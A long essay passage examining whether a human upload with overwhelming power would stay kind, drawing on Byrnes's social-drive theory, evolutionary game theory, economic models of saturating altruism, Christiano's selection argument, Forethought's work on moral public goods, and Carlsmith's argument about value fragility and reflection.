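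He explains decent conduct mainly by two drives, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that she is suffering. Approval Reward is the same response when the friend is thinking about you, so it feels good when she likes what you are doing. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces both. These are deep structures of the kind that tsvibt expects to be harder to model than the cortex. The circuit is still a hypothesis, because nobody has found the cells that would form it.

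Both drives work even when the other person is absent. Byrnes compares this to fear of a spider, which would be useless if it stopped when you shut your eyes. Imagining a friend's reaction triggers some of the same response in the brain as the reaction itself. According to *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), this happens thousands of times a day and explains why people take pride in following norms when nobody is watching.

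The two drives also limit each other. Someone with a great deal of sympathy and no interest in approval might put unhappy people on a permanent drug drip against their will, because the drugs would make them feel wonderful. Byrnes thinks people respect what others want for themselves mainly because of Approval Reward. An upload who kept sympathy but lost Approval Reward could therefore be dangerous without being selfish.

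### Kindness that is only a habit

Some AI researchers think kindness needs no special drive. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises from the way brains learn, because "I am happy" and "he is happy" are similar thoughts and the good feeling spreads from one to the other. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that brains are good at telling similar things apart. Someone who loves tofu and hates feta doesn't start enjoying feta just because both are white and come in cubes. A baby might briefly enjoy seeing another baby get a hug, but would soon learn that watching a hug doesn't provide the warmth of getting one.

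A commenter suggested that small children might instead learn to want the people around them to be happy, because they depend on those people and keeping them happy leads to food and smiles. Byrnes doubts that this would last. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but he started without a second thought when he was old enough. If a child learned to care about her parents only because it was useful, he sees no reason why she would keep caring once she no longer needed them, when she would drop the rule against driving at once.

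The commenter answered that being nice gets a good response almost everywhere, so the habit would always be useful. That is fair for ordinary adults, but an upload with absolute power would be one of the few exceptions. Another commenter pointed out that people can avoid the discomfort of imagining someone's pain by not thinking about it, which has almost no consequences for them when that person is powerless.

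Barnett, who takes a middle position, thinks that people turn useful rules into moral principles, partly because others trust someone who thinks theft is wrong more than someone who thinks it is unprofitable. He thinks these principles survive a sudden change of circumstances, but that with enough time people adopt new ones that suit their new situation. Byrnes objects that wearing shoes that fit and using a bookmark are also useful, yet nobody feels guilty about neglecting either. He takes this as evidence that the drive for approval is innate. Barnett agrees that only some useful rules become moral ones, and that teaching strongly influences which ones do.

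If Barnett is right, the upload's decency would fade gradually, though this might not take long in calendar time. A mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience ten years in less than four days.

### Which drives need equals

Byrnes went back and forth on whether approval can restrain someone with overwhelming power. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. He is writing about an AI with human-like drives, but most of the argument also applies to an upload, who would have actual human drives.

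The pessimist argues that a being that wanted admiration and could alter minds would get the most by brainwashing people into adoring it. The pessimist also thinks that conscience rests on a faint fear of exposure. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, and he can imagine this because it could happen. A vastly cleverer liar could be certain of not getting caught.

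The optimist replies that people also want to live up to the standards of figures they don't try to brainwash, such as Jesus or a cartoon character. Byrnes hates the idea of getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he happily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. His honesty therefore seems to come from how he sees himself rather than from a fear of displeasing others. The pessimist thinks such pride needs to be reinforced by real approval and real embarrassment, and that people start to behave badly without them. The optimist offers the counterexample of Lee Kuan Yew, who held a great deal of power in Singapore for thirty years and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Byrnes admits that Lee never had absolute power, and a single ruler is weak evidence either way.

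Byrnes thinks some virtuous motives survive extreme differences in power, but only if they form in the right way. People may take pride in something because those they admire value it, or because they already liked it. For example, a man might become a proud wine expert because his friends are, or because he loves wine. Byrnes thinks his own honesty began the second way, since he has always hated being confused and loved working things out. An upload whose honesty began that way depends less on other people's approval than one who learned it from colleagues she admired.

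People feel sympathy even for those with far less power, such as babies. But by Byrnes's account, sympathy is weaker towards people who seem unimportant, and it reverses towards enemies. Because another person's suffering is unpleasant to think about, people are also tempted to look away, or to decide that the sufferer is fine, is hardly a person, or deserves it. Power makes all of these responses easier. A ruler can avoid seeing the people she harms, and they can't force her to pay attention.

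### What the theory can decide

If the strong player who gets 4 points from open conflict also has a conscience like the one in the $500 example, she loses *c* points in each round she cheats or fights. *T* and *P* both fall by *c*, and her threshold becomes 2 − *c*. If *c* is 0.5, the threshold is 1.5, so she still attacks however patient she is. If *c* is 1.5, a fight is worth only 2.5 points to her, so she would rather cooperate, and her threshold returns to 0.5, its value before she became strong. If *c* is 2 or more, she cooperates even if nobody can retaliate.

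Evolutionary theory is informative about everything in that calculation except *c*. It gives good reason to expect that returned favours, reputation and the threat of punishment would stop protecting ordinary people from someone who neither needs nor fears them, and that some motives don't depend on any of these. But a population with a *c* of 0.5 and one with a *c* of 2 could both have evolved in the ways biologists describe, and, as with the $500, we could hardly distinguish them by their ordinary good behaviour.

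## Economic theory: what a small share of altruism does when wealth and time grow

If concern for others is worth only $500 to the dispatcher's upload, it wouldn't stop her from seizing a continent, but it might still influence what she does with it. That concern restrains her only if it outweighs everything she would gain by wronging others. It can direct her spending as long as it outweighs her next-best use for the money, which may not be very valuable to someone who already has nearly everything she wants. The effect of a weak motive then depends more on how quickly her other desires are satisfied than on how weak the motive is.

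### The saturation argument

People get less from most selfish pleasures as they buy more of them, so a tenth house adds little to the first nine. Concern for strangers may work differently, because the millionth child cured of malaria gains as much as the first. A desire *saturates* when more resources hardly satisfy it any further. If selfish desires saturate and altruistic ones don't, a person who keeps getting richer will eventually spend most of her resources on altruism, even if she was never very altruistic. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, sets out this argument and then criticises it.

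A small model shows how it works. Someone divides a budget between selfish spending *s* and altruistic spending *m*. Her own satisfaction has a weight of 0.9 and her altruistic satisfaction a weight of 0.1. Suppose that selfish satisfaction is logarithmic, so that each doubling of *s* adds the same amount, and that altruistic satisfaction is linear, so that each extra unit of *m* does. She then maximises

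0.9 × ln *s* + 0.1 × *m*.

One more unit spent on herself is worth 0.9/*s* to her, where *s* is the amount she already spends on herself, and one more unit spent on strangers is worth 0.1. The two are equal when *s* is 9, so with a budget of 10 she spends 9 on herself and gives away 1. With a budget of 1,000 she still spends 9 on herself and gives away 991.

If both kinds of satisfaction are logarithmic, she sets 0.9/*s* equal to 0.1/*m*, so she spends nine times as much on herself as she gives away, however rich she is. If selfish satisfaction is linear and altruistic satisfaction is logarithmic, she stops giving once *m* reaches one ninth of a unit and spends the rest on herself.

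| Selfish satisfaction | Altruistic satisfaction | Altruistic share of 10 | Of 1,000 | Of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Linear | 10% | 99.1% | 99.999% |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 1.1% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |

The weights in this illustration are made up, and real people have many desires that are satisfied at different rates. But the top two rows are identical at a budget of 10. Someone who saw this person give away a tenth at that level of wealth couldn't tell whether she would give away a tenth or nearly everything if she became richer. The household budgets that Barnett cites have the same limitation, because they show how much people give at one level of wealth.

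The argument works even if altruism isn't linear, as long as additional altruistic spending loses value more slowly than additional selfish spending. Suppose altruistic satisfaction is logarithmic, but the value of another selfish unit falls with the square of selfish spending, as 0.9/*s*². The altruistic share is then 40% of a budget of 10, 91% of 1,000 and 99.7% of a million.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives two reasons why altruistic desires might be roughly linear. First, someone may think that the value of helping people here shouldn't depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies. Given some standard technical assumptions, this implies that helping twice as many people is twice as good. Second, even if someone thinks that value levels off, the universe may already contain far more good than she could ever add.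 Her contribution would then cover only a tiny, nearly straight stretch of the curve.

Both reasons concern what a consistent altruist would want, but most people don't give like one. The same paper observes that people who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought rarely increase the share of their income they donate. They act as if they had set aside a fixed fraction for good causes, as in the middle row of the table. A person would also act this way if selfish and altruistic parts of her mind bargained over her money and both had logarithmic desires. If the altruistic part's desires were linear instead, its share would grow with her budget, but slowly. With a tenth of the bargaining power, it would get about 42% of a budget of 1,000 and 59% of a budget of 1 million.

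### Selfish desires that never fill up

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, object that people could have or develop selfish desires that are nearly linear too. Someone might collect galaxies as others collect stamps. In their longer essay, they add that a person might want 2,000 years of bliss, or 2,000 blissful copies of herself, twice as much as 1,000. She might also want ever more shrines to her own image while knowing they do nobody else any good.

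Enhancement makes such desires easier to act on. A rich person today has perhaps ninety years and one body, which can consume only so much. That bodily limit may be part of why selfish desires seem to saturate. The dispatcher's upload, however, could use each additional computer to run longer or to run another copy of herself. Partial concern could expand in the same way if she wanted each of her children to have a billion happy years and a billion happy descendants.

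If a person's selfish and altruistic desires are both linear, she spends all her money on the one with the greater weight. With weights of 0.9 for herself and 0.1 for others, a dollar spent on herself is always worth nine times as much to her as a dollar given away, so she gives nothing at any level of wealth. Someone who gives a tenth today could end up giving nearly everything, a tenth or nothing as she grows richer, depending on how much she values each extra dollar of selfish or altruistic spending at levels of wealth she has never had.

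The preference that ends up receiving most resources may be one that nobody has noticed. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources will go to whichever preferences saturate most slowly, but those preferences may be selfish or ideological. Suppose the dispatcher spends $50 a year on old enamel bus badges, and her liking for them never fades. If a dollar's worth of badges always pleases her slightly more than a dollar's worth of help for strangers, an extremely rich upload with her desires would fill solar systems with badges. Nobody could predict this from her budget today, since she spends forty times as much on malaria.

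Competition for status can also use up any amount of wealth. Economists call a good *positional* if people value it for how it compares with what others have. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who wants more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival. If the rival also wants to have more, each new work by one gives the other a reason to build another, and both can spend everything they have without either getting ahead. In a comment on the shorter article, Moorhouse adds that social competition still affects how the very rich behave, and that thinking about ethics competes with other uses of their free time.

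This is more of a problem for a society of uploads than for a single upload who is richer than everybody else. She is already first, and can stay there without spending much as long as nobody catches up. Among rivals, the outcome depends largely on what they admire. If they competed for status by trying to cure the most diseases, they would do a great deal of good even if none of them cared about the patients.

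### How far the evidence has to stretch

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the modest giving of today's billionaires, about 6% of income by their estimate, is weak evidence that much greater wealth won't make people much more generous. But present differences in wealth are tiny compared with those in the argument. A fortune of $600 billion is ten million times the dispatcher's take-home pay, or seven orders of magnitude. The sun gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, which is thirteen orders of magnitude, and the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, which adds another eleven. So the LessWrong commenter who complained about extrapolating to forty orders of magnitude had a reasonable point, even if the exact number is debatable.

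The behaviour of billionaires is weak evidence against selfish desires saturating at astronomical wealth. Someone whose selfish desires saturated at a trillion dollars a year would look insatiable at every level of wealth that anyone has reached. In the first row of the table, for example, a person with a budget below 9 gives nothing, and her behaviour gives no sign that she would give away almost everything above that amount.

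It isn't evidence for saturation either. The main reason to expect generosity to appear only beyond the range anyone has observed is that people seem to run out of selfish things to buy. That reason is based on desires tied to a human body, which an upload no longer has. If she can buy more life and more copies of herself, she may not run out.

### Selection for patience

The saturation argument is about what one person does as she gets richer. In 2013 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked which people would end up with the resources. He argued that competition between agents who can plan far ahead and copy their own values would favour patient agents, whether or not they were selfish. Many people assume instead that competition favours the selfish, so that altruists will eventually lose out.

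Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. The altruist will first survive, gather resources and defend herself, just as he does, or agree with others to stop him expanding. She will spend her resources on happy people later, because if she started with that, her rival would take everything else. Since both follow much the same strategy, there is little reason to expect selection to favor his values over hers.

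Christiano gives two reasons why evolution didn't work like this in the past. First, animals rarely plan for distant goals. Those that leave many descendants do so because they want food, sex and safety now, so selection had to favour those immediate wants. Second, parents can't reliably pass on their values, because a child is a very inexact copy with its own opinions. Charitable foundations have a similar problem. They can only grow by hiring people, and over time the staff pull the foundation's values back towards those of the people available to hire. An agent that can plan over centuries and make exact copies of itself doesn't have either problem.

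Selection would then favour caring about the distant future. Suppose wealth earns 5% a year. Altruists start with 1% of all wealth and save everything, while everyone else spends 3% of their wealth each year, so their wealth grows only about 2% a year. The altruists would own about 15% of all wealth after a hundred years, 77% after two hundred and 98% after three hundred. These rates are made up, but any difference in growth rates has the same effect if it lasts long enough. Christiano thinks patience works similarly in families, where people who care about the future may have more children, and in politics, where some people use their influence to shape the government of a century from now instead of winning this year's vote.

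He concludes that desires about what happens to oneself in the near term will eventually have little influence. He expects the remaining long-term desires to look a lot like the moral views people profess today. He guesses that a bargain among them would be perhaps ten times worse than a future run entirely on his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits he based this picture mostly on academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

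The weak point is the step from patience to altruism. Today the two often go together, because a selfish person of seventy has little reason to save for 2300. The dispatcher's upload might expect to be alive then. If she wants a million years of pleasure for herself, she will save as much as any altruist, and selection will favour her just as much. Christiano limits his conclusion to a narrow idea of personal identity, which uploading might widen. Forethought similarly objects that people who don't discount the future may be selfish or devoted to a misguided ideology.

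Selection also takes time, and according to the essay, people may make the most important decisions soon and make them permanent. In the example above, if the division of resources were fixed after fifty years, the altruists would be left with about 4%. Patient people also have to be able to keep what they save. If impatient neighbours can seize it, selection favours whoever is best at seizing things. Exact copying helps only if the copies keep their values as they learn and change, and nobody has shown that uploads would.

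This selection doesn't happen if one upload already controls everything. She has no competitors to outlast, so her actions depend on her own mix of motives. Selection could still happen among her copies if she makes many of them and lets them differ, but she could prevent that by keeping them alike.

### Most of the value from 1% of the resources

Christiano also claimed that altruists would produce most of the value in the future even if they controlled only 1% of the resources. For that to be true, a unit of altruistic spending would have to do more than 99 times as much good as a unit of other spending, because everyone else would control 99 times as many resources.

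Christiano thinks the ratio could well be that high. He values a world with twice as many happy people twice as much, and selfish people have little reason to create as many happy people as they can or to make sure that new minds enjoy their lives. A selfish civilisation might run mostly on machines that feel nothing, or on minds that badly want to survive but take no joy in it. People who don't think that creating more happy people makes the world better will probably get a much lower ratio. Christiano called his thoughts on this comparison mostly vague hand-waving.

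The claim could also be true even if the future is bad. It assumes that selfish spending is neutral or mildly good, whereas Barnett worries that it could do harm. If the harm is large enough, altruists could produce nearly all the good in the universe and still not make up for it.

### When everyone would rather pay

Christiano later used the term *moral public good* for something that many people want for moral reasons and that satisfies all of them no matter who pays for it, such as an end to extreme poverty. Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid for it.

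Suppose 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on a shared moral aim as much as one cent spent on themselves. None of them would donate alone, because each would give up a dollar for something worth a cent to them. But if they all give a dollar, the aim receives $1,000, which is worth $10 to each of them. Observers who watched them one at a time would conclude that they cared about nobody else, yet all of them would vote for a one-dollar tax on everyone to fund the aim.

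The agreement is worthwhile whenever the number of people multiplied by the value each puts on a shared dollar is more than 1, which in this example takes just over a hundred people. Forethought's paper finds it quite plausible that future people will value selfish spending a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared aims, and somewhat plausible that the ratio will be in the billions. The agreement would need at least as many people as the ratio.

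To show what this does to a whole economy, the paper imagines $100 trillion and people with three desires. They want ordinary comforts, which give diminishing returns. They want simulations of themselves, and always value another dollar's worth equally. They also want a shared good, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people, but each dollar of it is worth five billion times less to them than a dollar of simulations. In symbols, each person's satisfaction is

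√*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*g*,

where *x* is spending on comforts, *y* spending on simulations of oneself and *g* everyone's total spending on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Comforts | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
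| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Without coordination, each person buys comforts up to $400, where another dollar's worth adds only 0.025, and then switches to simulations. With coordination, each dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, so giving it is worth 0.05 to her, twice the value of a dollar of simulations. She therefore stops buying comforts at $100 and puts everything else into the shared good. Everyone in the table has the same motives, so a population of enhanced people could be extremely generous while a single ruler with the same character gave nothing.

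A sole ruler gives away more if her selfish desires saturate. The paper considers people who want only one unit of resources for themselves, but would rather have that unit than help others. With 10,000 units, a single ruler keeps one and gives away 9,999. If 1,000 such people share the same resources, they keep 1,000 units and give away at most 9,000, unless coordination multiplies the value of giving enough to make them sacrifice their own units. So when nobody can coordinate, spreading power more widely can reduce altruistic spending. The dispatcher's upload has nobody to bargain with, so how much she gives depends almost entirely on whether her selfish desires saturate.

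The paper suggests a way for her to bargain with people she can never meet. In *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, she treats her own choice as evidence about what similar minds will choose elsewhere in a very large universe. If she spends on something they all value, she can expect many of them to do the same, so she can expect far more of it than her own money would buy. This works only if the universe contains a great many minds whose decisions resemble hers and she accepts a disputed theory of rational choice. Someone who thinks that only the effects of her actions matter would keep buying simulations of herself.

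For everyone else, the difficulty is getting people to pay. If the other 999 people pay their dollar, the last person gains $9.99 by keeping hers and only $9 by joining in. Forethought's paper favors taxes for this reason, with power widely shared and governments able to make people contribute to aims they have voted for. But if the upload is stronger than any government, she can refuse to pay them.

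Voluntary contracts are an unreliable way to fund a shared good. An *assurance contract* takes effect only if enough people sign it. Requiring everyone to sign lets one stubborn or confused person block it, while requiring only 90% tempts each person to leave the signing to others. The paper models this second case with 1,000 people who can each pledge a dollar and who value a dollar spent on the shared good 1% as much as a dollar spent on themselves. In equilibrium, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract takes effect only about 33% of the time. With 100 million people who value the good at 0.001%, success would be worth $900 to each person for a payment of $1, but it happens about once in 100,000 attempts.

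It is also unclear what people would fund. They might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave large parts of space empty. A nationalist who values benefits to her country a hundred times as much as benefits to everyone would rather coordinate with a billion fellow citizens than with ten billion people worldwide. Coordination could also make a group easier to extort, since anyone who wants its money can threaten to cause something all its members hate. And if people set aside a fixed share for good causes, making each donated dollar go further won't lead them to donate more.

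Enhanced people could avoid paying for shared projects in a way that ordinary people can't. An upload who expects to be asked to contribute could edit herself so that she no longer cares about the shared aim. She would then refuse to pay, truthfully saying that she doesn't care about it, and the others would fund what she used to want. The organisers could respond by asking everyone who had ever cared about the aim to contribute, and cancelling the project if anyone refused. This would remove the advantage of editing, but only if the organisers committed to it before the uploads edited themselves. If all the uploads edited themselves first, nobody would want the project any more.

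## Whether human values would survive reflection and self-modification

An upload who can edit herself to avoid paying for something might also come to want different things after thinking for a subjective century, or engineers might alter what she wants by accident while trying to make her cleverer. Economic arguments about giving take people's desires as fixed, so they can't predict what she would do after either change.

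*Reflection* means thinking through one's values, with more knowledge and time, and revising them. *Value drift* is a change in a mind's values that the mind did not choose and would not have endorsed beforehand. The two can look the same from outside. Suppose the dispatcher's upload stops feeling that her own children matter more than anyone else's. That is reflection if an argument she wanted to hear out changed her mind, but value drift if a technician adjusted the wrong circuit.

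### The hope that people agree underneath

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed that a superintelligent machine should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He called this goal *coherent extrapolated volition*. Suppose the dispatcher opposes a new depot next to her children's school because of the fumes, not knowing that all the buses will be electric. If she knew, she would want the depot to go ahead, so that is her extrapolated wish. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to correct much deeper wishes in the same way, such as how much she cares about people in other countries.

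"Coherent" refers to agreement between people. The machine would act where their extrapolated wishes agree. If those wishes mostly conflict, the proposal is useless, and the design includes a check that would shut the machine down. Yudkowsky therefore allowed for disagreement, but elsewhere he wrote as though people had a great deal in common. He suggested that even a psychopath shares a moral framework with everyone else if, once fully informed, the psychopath would choose to take a pill that made him care about people. He conceded that some psychopaths might refuse.

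The dispatcher's upload would have something like that pill, since she could turn her concern for strangers up or down. Her choice would depend on which desires she wants to have. Two women with identical household budgets, each giving 3%, might choose differently. One who feels she ought to give more might make herself more generous, while one who gives to quiet her conscience might remove it and stop giving.

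### Which minds people would trust

In January 2026, some LessWrong users discussed the document that describes the character Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, thought there was almost no chance that Claude would steer humanity to a glorious future if put in charge. Another participant asked whether he would say the same of a random human if someone uploaded the person's brain and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to raise its IQ and working memory.

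Habryka answered mainly about himself. He would expect a great future if he uploaded himself, cautiously made himself smarter and took time to reflect. He thought the questioner's plan would also turn out well, provided the engineers chose a reasonable way of raising intelligence. He gave no figure for a random human, though the questioner took him to mean that a random human's chance was only a little lower than his own.

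Habryka was asked about a dolphin, an octopus and a chimpanzee. He guessed that the dolphin and the chimpanzee would be quite bad, and gave no separate verdict on the octopus. He was only about 75% confident that humans wouldn't be very happy in a world that was ideal by such an animal's standards. His reasoning concerns the process as much as the starting values. A dolphin probably has no preferences about how to become smarter or which changes to its mind are safe, and those preferences determine much of the outcome. The dispatcher does have such preferences. For example, she would refuse a change that made her stop loving her children, if she could identify it among a thousand proposed changes.

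Habryka's case for trusting humans starts with game theory. He thinks whoever becomes the upload has good reason to share the future with the people who could have been chosen instead. In a simple example, 1,000 people have an equal chance of being chosen, and the winner will control a million units of resources. If satisfaction is the square root of resources, having four times as much makes a person only twice as satisfied. Owning everything then gives a satisfaction of 1,000, and an equal share gives about 32. Before the draw, a one-in-a-thousand chance of owning everything is worth only 1 on average, so everybody would rather promise to share.

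After the draw, the winner loses 968 by keeping the promise, and nobody can make her keep it. She will share only if she feels bound by an agreement that she would have made, or if she accepts a theory of rational choice like the one behind evidential cooperation. If her desires don't saturate, she had no selfish reason to promise, because one chance in a thousand of getting everything is worth as much to her as a guaranteed thousandth of it.

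People may not need to follow this reasoning. Habryka thinks such situations have left them with deep fairness instincts, which have a decent chance of growing into real care for others. But those instincts evolved among people who could refuse a bad deal, leave or hit back.

He also thinks that most people in past civilisations lived decent lives and looked after their families, and that scarcity caused much of the bad behaviour. Factory farming doesn't fit this account well. As Forethought points out, it didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. And even the mostly selfish people Barnett describes look after their families.

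Finally, Habryka describes himself as a kind of trustee. Other people have given him money and influence to protect humanity, so he tries to use them for what humanity values rather than what he personally values. An upload who felt the same way would be much safer than her private budget suggests. But nobody entrusted the dispatcher with anything, and Habryka, who has spent years working on risks to humanity, is not representative of people in general.

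Another commenter ranked minds by how well things would go if they became vastly more intelligent. A very careful humanity came first, followed by the best and most careful single human, a random philosophy professor, a random human, a civilisation of octopuses or chimpanzees wise enough not to destroy itself, a single octopus or chimpanzee, and finally Claude. The commenter thought nearly every step down the list would be a real tragedy, and hoped even the best human would quickly find a way to share power with everyone else again, because that person might go somewhat crazy or make major mistakes.

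The same commenter saw a danger in altruism itself. A mind with enormous resources could create almost any beings, and existing humans are unlikely to be the happiest or most interesting of them. A mind that cared equally about everyone who could exist would therefore use its resources for other beings. The commenter guessed that perhaps 1% of individuals from social species would stay kind to the beings they actually meet. The problem is real, though that figure is pure intuition. The 3% of her budget that the dispatcher gives to strangers protects living people only if she cares specifically about people who already exist.

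### Carlsmith's argument

Many people who fear AI believe that a mind's behaviour in familiar conditions is a poor guide to what it would do with unlimited power. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases a core argument of a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares as saying that knowing a mind was produced by natural selection or training does little to help predict what it will want in other circumstances. Natural selection produced human minds too, yet according to tsvibt, Yudkowsky suggests raising human intelligence as a way, perhaps the main way, to escape destruction by AI.

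Carlsmith examines this tension in *An even deeper atheism*, starting from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that losing a single ingredient could make the future worthless. If people stopped getting bored, for example, they might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience.

The supporting argument is that two sets of values can agree about all the options people normally face and still disagree about the best option in a far larger range. Someone who searches that larger range for the best option by one set of values may find something that, by the other set, is no better than a random arrangement of matter. The blogger Scott Alexander compares this to trains around San Francisco. Either the Red Line or the Green Line will do between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but the Red Line ends in Richmond and the Green Line in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.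 Similarly, most moral views agree that stealing from the poor is bad and disagree only in extreme cases.

How much a small difference in values matters depends on how those values combine. Suppose the upload wants only pleasure, *x*, and her neighbour wants both pleasure and variety, *y*. The upload spends all 100 units of resources on pleasure. If the neighbour's satisfaction is *x* × *y*, it falls to zero, whereas an even split would have given her 2,500. If her satisfaction is *x* + *y*, she gets 100 either way and loses nothing. Yudkowsky's claim requires values to combine in a way closer to multiplication than addition.

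Carlsmith also mentions an objection from Katja Grace, an AI researcher. Human faces are arguably fragile, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Omitting a whole ingredient may be an unusual mistake. Carlsmith agrees that the argument for fragility isn't conclusive.

If the argument does work, though, nothing in it exempts humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with bliss inside a simulation, and by Yudkowsky's standards they would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. Even people who agreed on maximising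 pleasure might disagree about what the perfect pleasure is.

Humans resemble each other much more than they resemble AI systems, and might come to agree after enough thought. Carlsmith calls such agreement a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Facts can correct a false belief, as when a bridge collapses under a load the engineer thought it would bear, but nothing in the world corrects a goal in that way. Soares expects an AI to start with conflicting impulses and end up with unpredictable values as it resolves them, and Carlsmith sees no reason why this wouldn't also describe a person.

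Partiality makes agreement even harder. Two complete egoists can have the same character and beliefs yet want incompatible futures, because each wants the universe for himself. So even if reflection gave all selfish people the same character and beliefs, they could still conflict as much as before.

Taken to its conclusion, the argument would lead each person to distrust everyone else and even her own future self, since a book or a love affair might change her slightly. Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He expects a great many humans to do much better than an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and he thinks being trustworthy enough to be given all the galaxies is an absurdly high standard. People have mostly not had to find out who would meet it, because other people's power keeps each of them in check. That explains how neighbours with different values can live together, but it gives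 little reassurance about an upload stronger than any government.

### Wanting what other people want

Readers of the essay suggested several reasons why humans might be safer than Carlsmith's argument implies. One reader suggested that people can want others to get what they want, whatever it is. If the upload wants this for her neighbour, she doesn't need to share or even understand the neighbour's love of opera, and their differences in taste do no harm, however powerful she becomes. The reader thought this desire would plausibly survive reflection in the right person, but not obviously in everyone.

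Byrnes's Approval Reward might be one source of such a desire. The desire would still have to compete with everything else the upload wants, and she would have to decide whose wishes count. Her neighbour may want one thing today and something different after a thousand years of thought.

Another reader imagined a world in which everyone wants food and nobody minds if other people starve. These people would still agree to build a machine that feeds everybody, because they need only a place in the future and their own values don't have to control it. This is a good reply for a population of egoists who have to reach an agreement, but it doesn't cover someone who already owns the machine and doesn't need anyone else to agree.

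A third suggestion was that ethical theories mostly justify what people already feel. In that case, an enhanced utilitarian might drop her theory if it required her to replace humanity with blissful machines, and human instincts would keep human plans compatible. Most people who have held alarming theories do seem to have put their instincts first. But an upload who noticed a conflict between her theory and her instincts could resolve it by editing the instincts.

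One reader thought that nobody, himself included, should feel confident of reflecting well alone. He knew how to reflect only as part of a social process among many people with roughly equal power. Equals point out mistakes that a person can't see, and they are hard to ignore. The upload could set a thousand copies of herself to argue with one another, but they would all have her blind spots. If this reader is right, she would reflect worst when she had no equals, which is also when the most would depend on her reflection.

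### Ten metres and a hundred miles

In their longer essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people's values could diverge after reflection, even though very different cultures already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Health is useful for almost any purpose, so people who disagree about what ultimately matters will still agree about vaccines. Once everyone is healthy and rich, they will have to decide what to use their health and wealth for. A life designed for the most intense pleasure might be an unchanging state of bliss, which someone who values fulfilling one's preferences would hardly regard as a life.

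People also have incentives to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressured it heavily to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. An upload whom nobody could pressure would lose this incentive to share her neighbours' views.

Present agreement on values may also be weak evidence of lasting agreement, because people have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who walk 10 metres from the same spot are still close together whatever directions they choose, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Uploads could also redesign themselves in many different ways and take advice from different superintelligent AIs, so people who began very similar could end up with little in common.

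The table shows how far apart the walkers end up for three ways of walking. The wandering walkers take one-metre steps in random directions, and the distances given for them are typical values. In the last row, a pull brings each walker 1% of the way back to the starting point before every step.

| How they walk | Apart after 10 metres | Apart after 100 miles |
|---|---|---|
| In straight lines, 10 degrees apart | 1.7 metres | 17 miles |
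| Wandering at random | 4.5 metres | 570 metres |
| Wandering, with a weak pull back | 4.3 metres | 10 metres |

All three pairs are close together after 10 metres, so we can't tell from present agreement which pair humans resemble. The walking analogy supports Moorhouse and MacAskill if nothing pulls people together, but even a weak pull would keep them close for ever if it lasted.

Moral truth, if it exists, might lead people to agree. In their main argument against expecting agreement, Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that it would make shared beliefs more likely, but they doubt that shared motives would follow. The truth might be strange and demanding, and people could accept it without acting on it, as many already do when they agree that they should give more to charity. Or, if believing it would force them to act, they might avoid learning it. If there is no moral truth, reflection can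 remove contradictions and factual mistakes, but countless consistent views would remain.

Past moral progress could be a sign of some other pull toward better values, but the essay suggests that liberal values may have spread by historical accident, or because economies needed educated workers and peaceful trade. Neither cause would necessarily last. Many improvements also came about because the victims protested. Chickens can't protest, and engineers could design artificial minds that never complain.

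Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to create a near-best future. Living people need much less than that from an upload to survive. Two uploads could disagree completely about the ideal galaxy and still both leave the Earth alone, giving up only one star in a hundred billion. Divergence in values is therefore a serious threat to anyone's hopes for the universe, but less of a threat to people who just want to survive.

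### Learning and becoming

An upload might also decline to reflect, or ignore the result. In Forethought's example, you buy your partner a birthday present even though you suspect that years of ethical thought would convince you that your partner deserves no special treatment. Other people might let their AI advisers question everything except one belief, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. And a selfish person could use reflection only to get better at pleasing herself.

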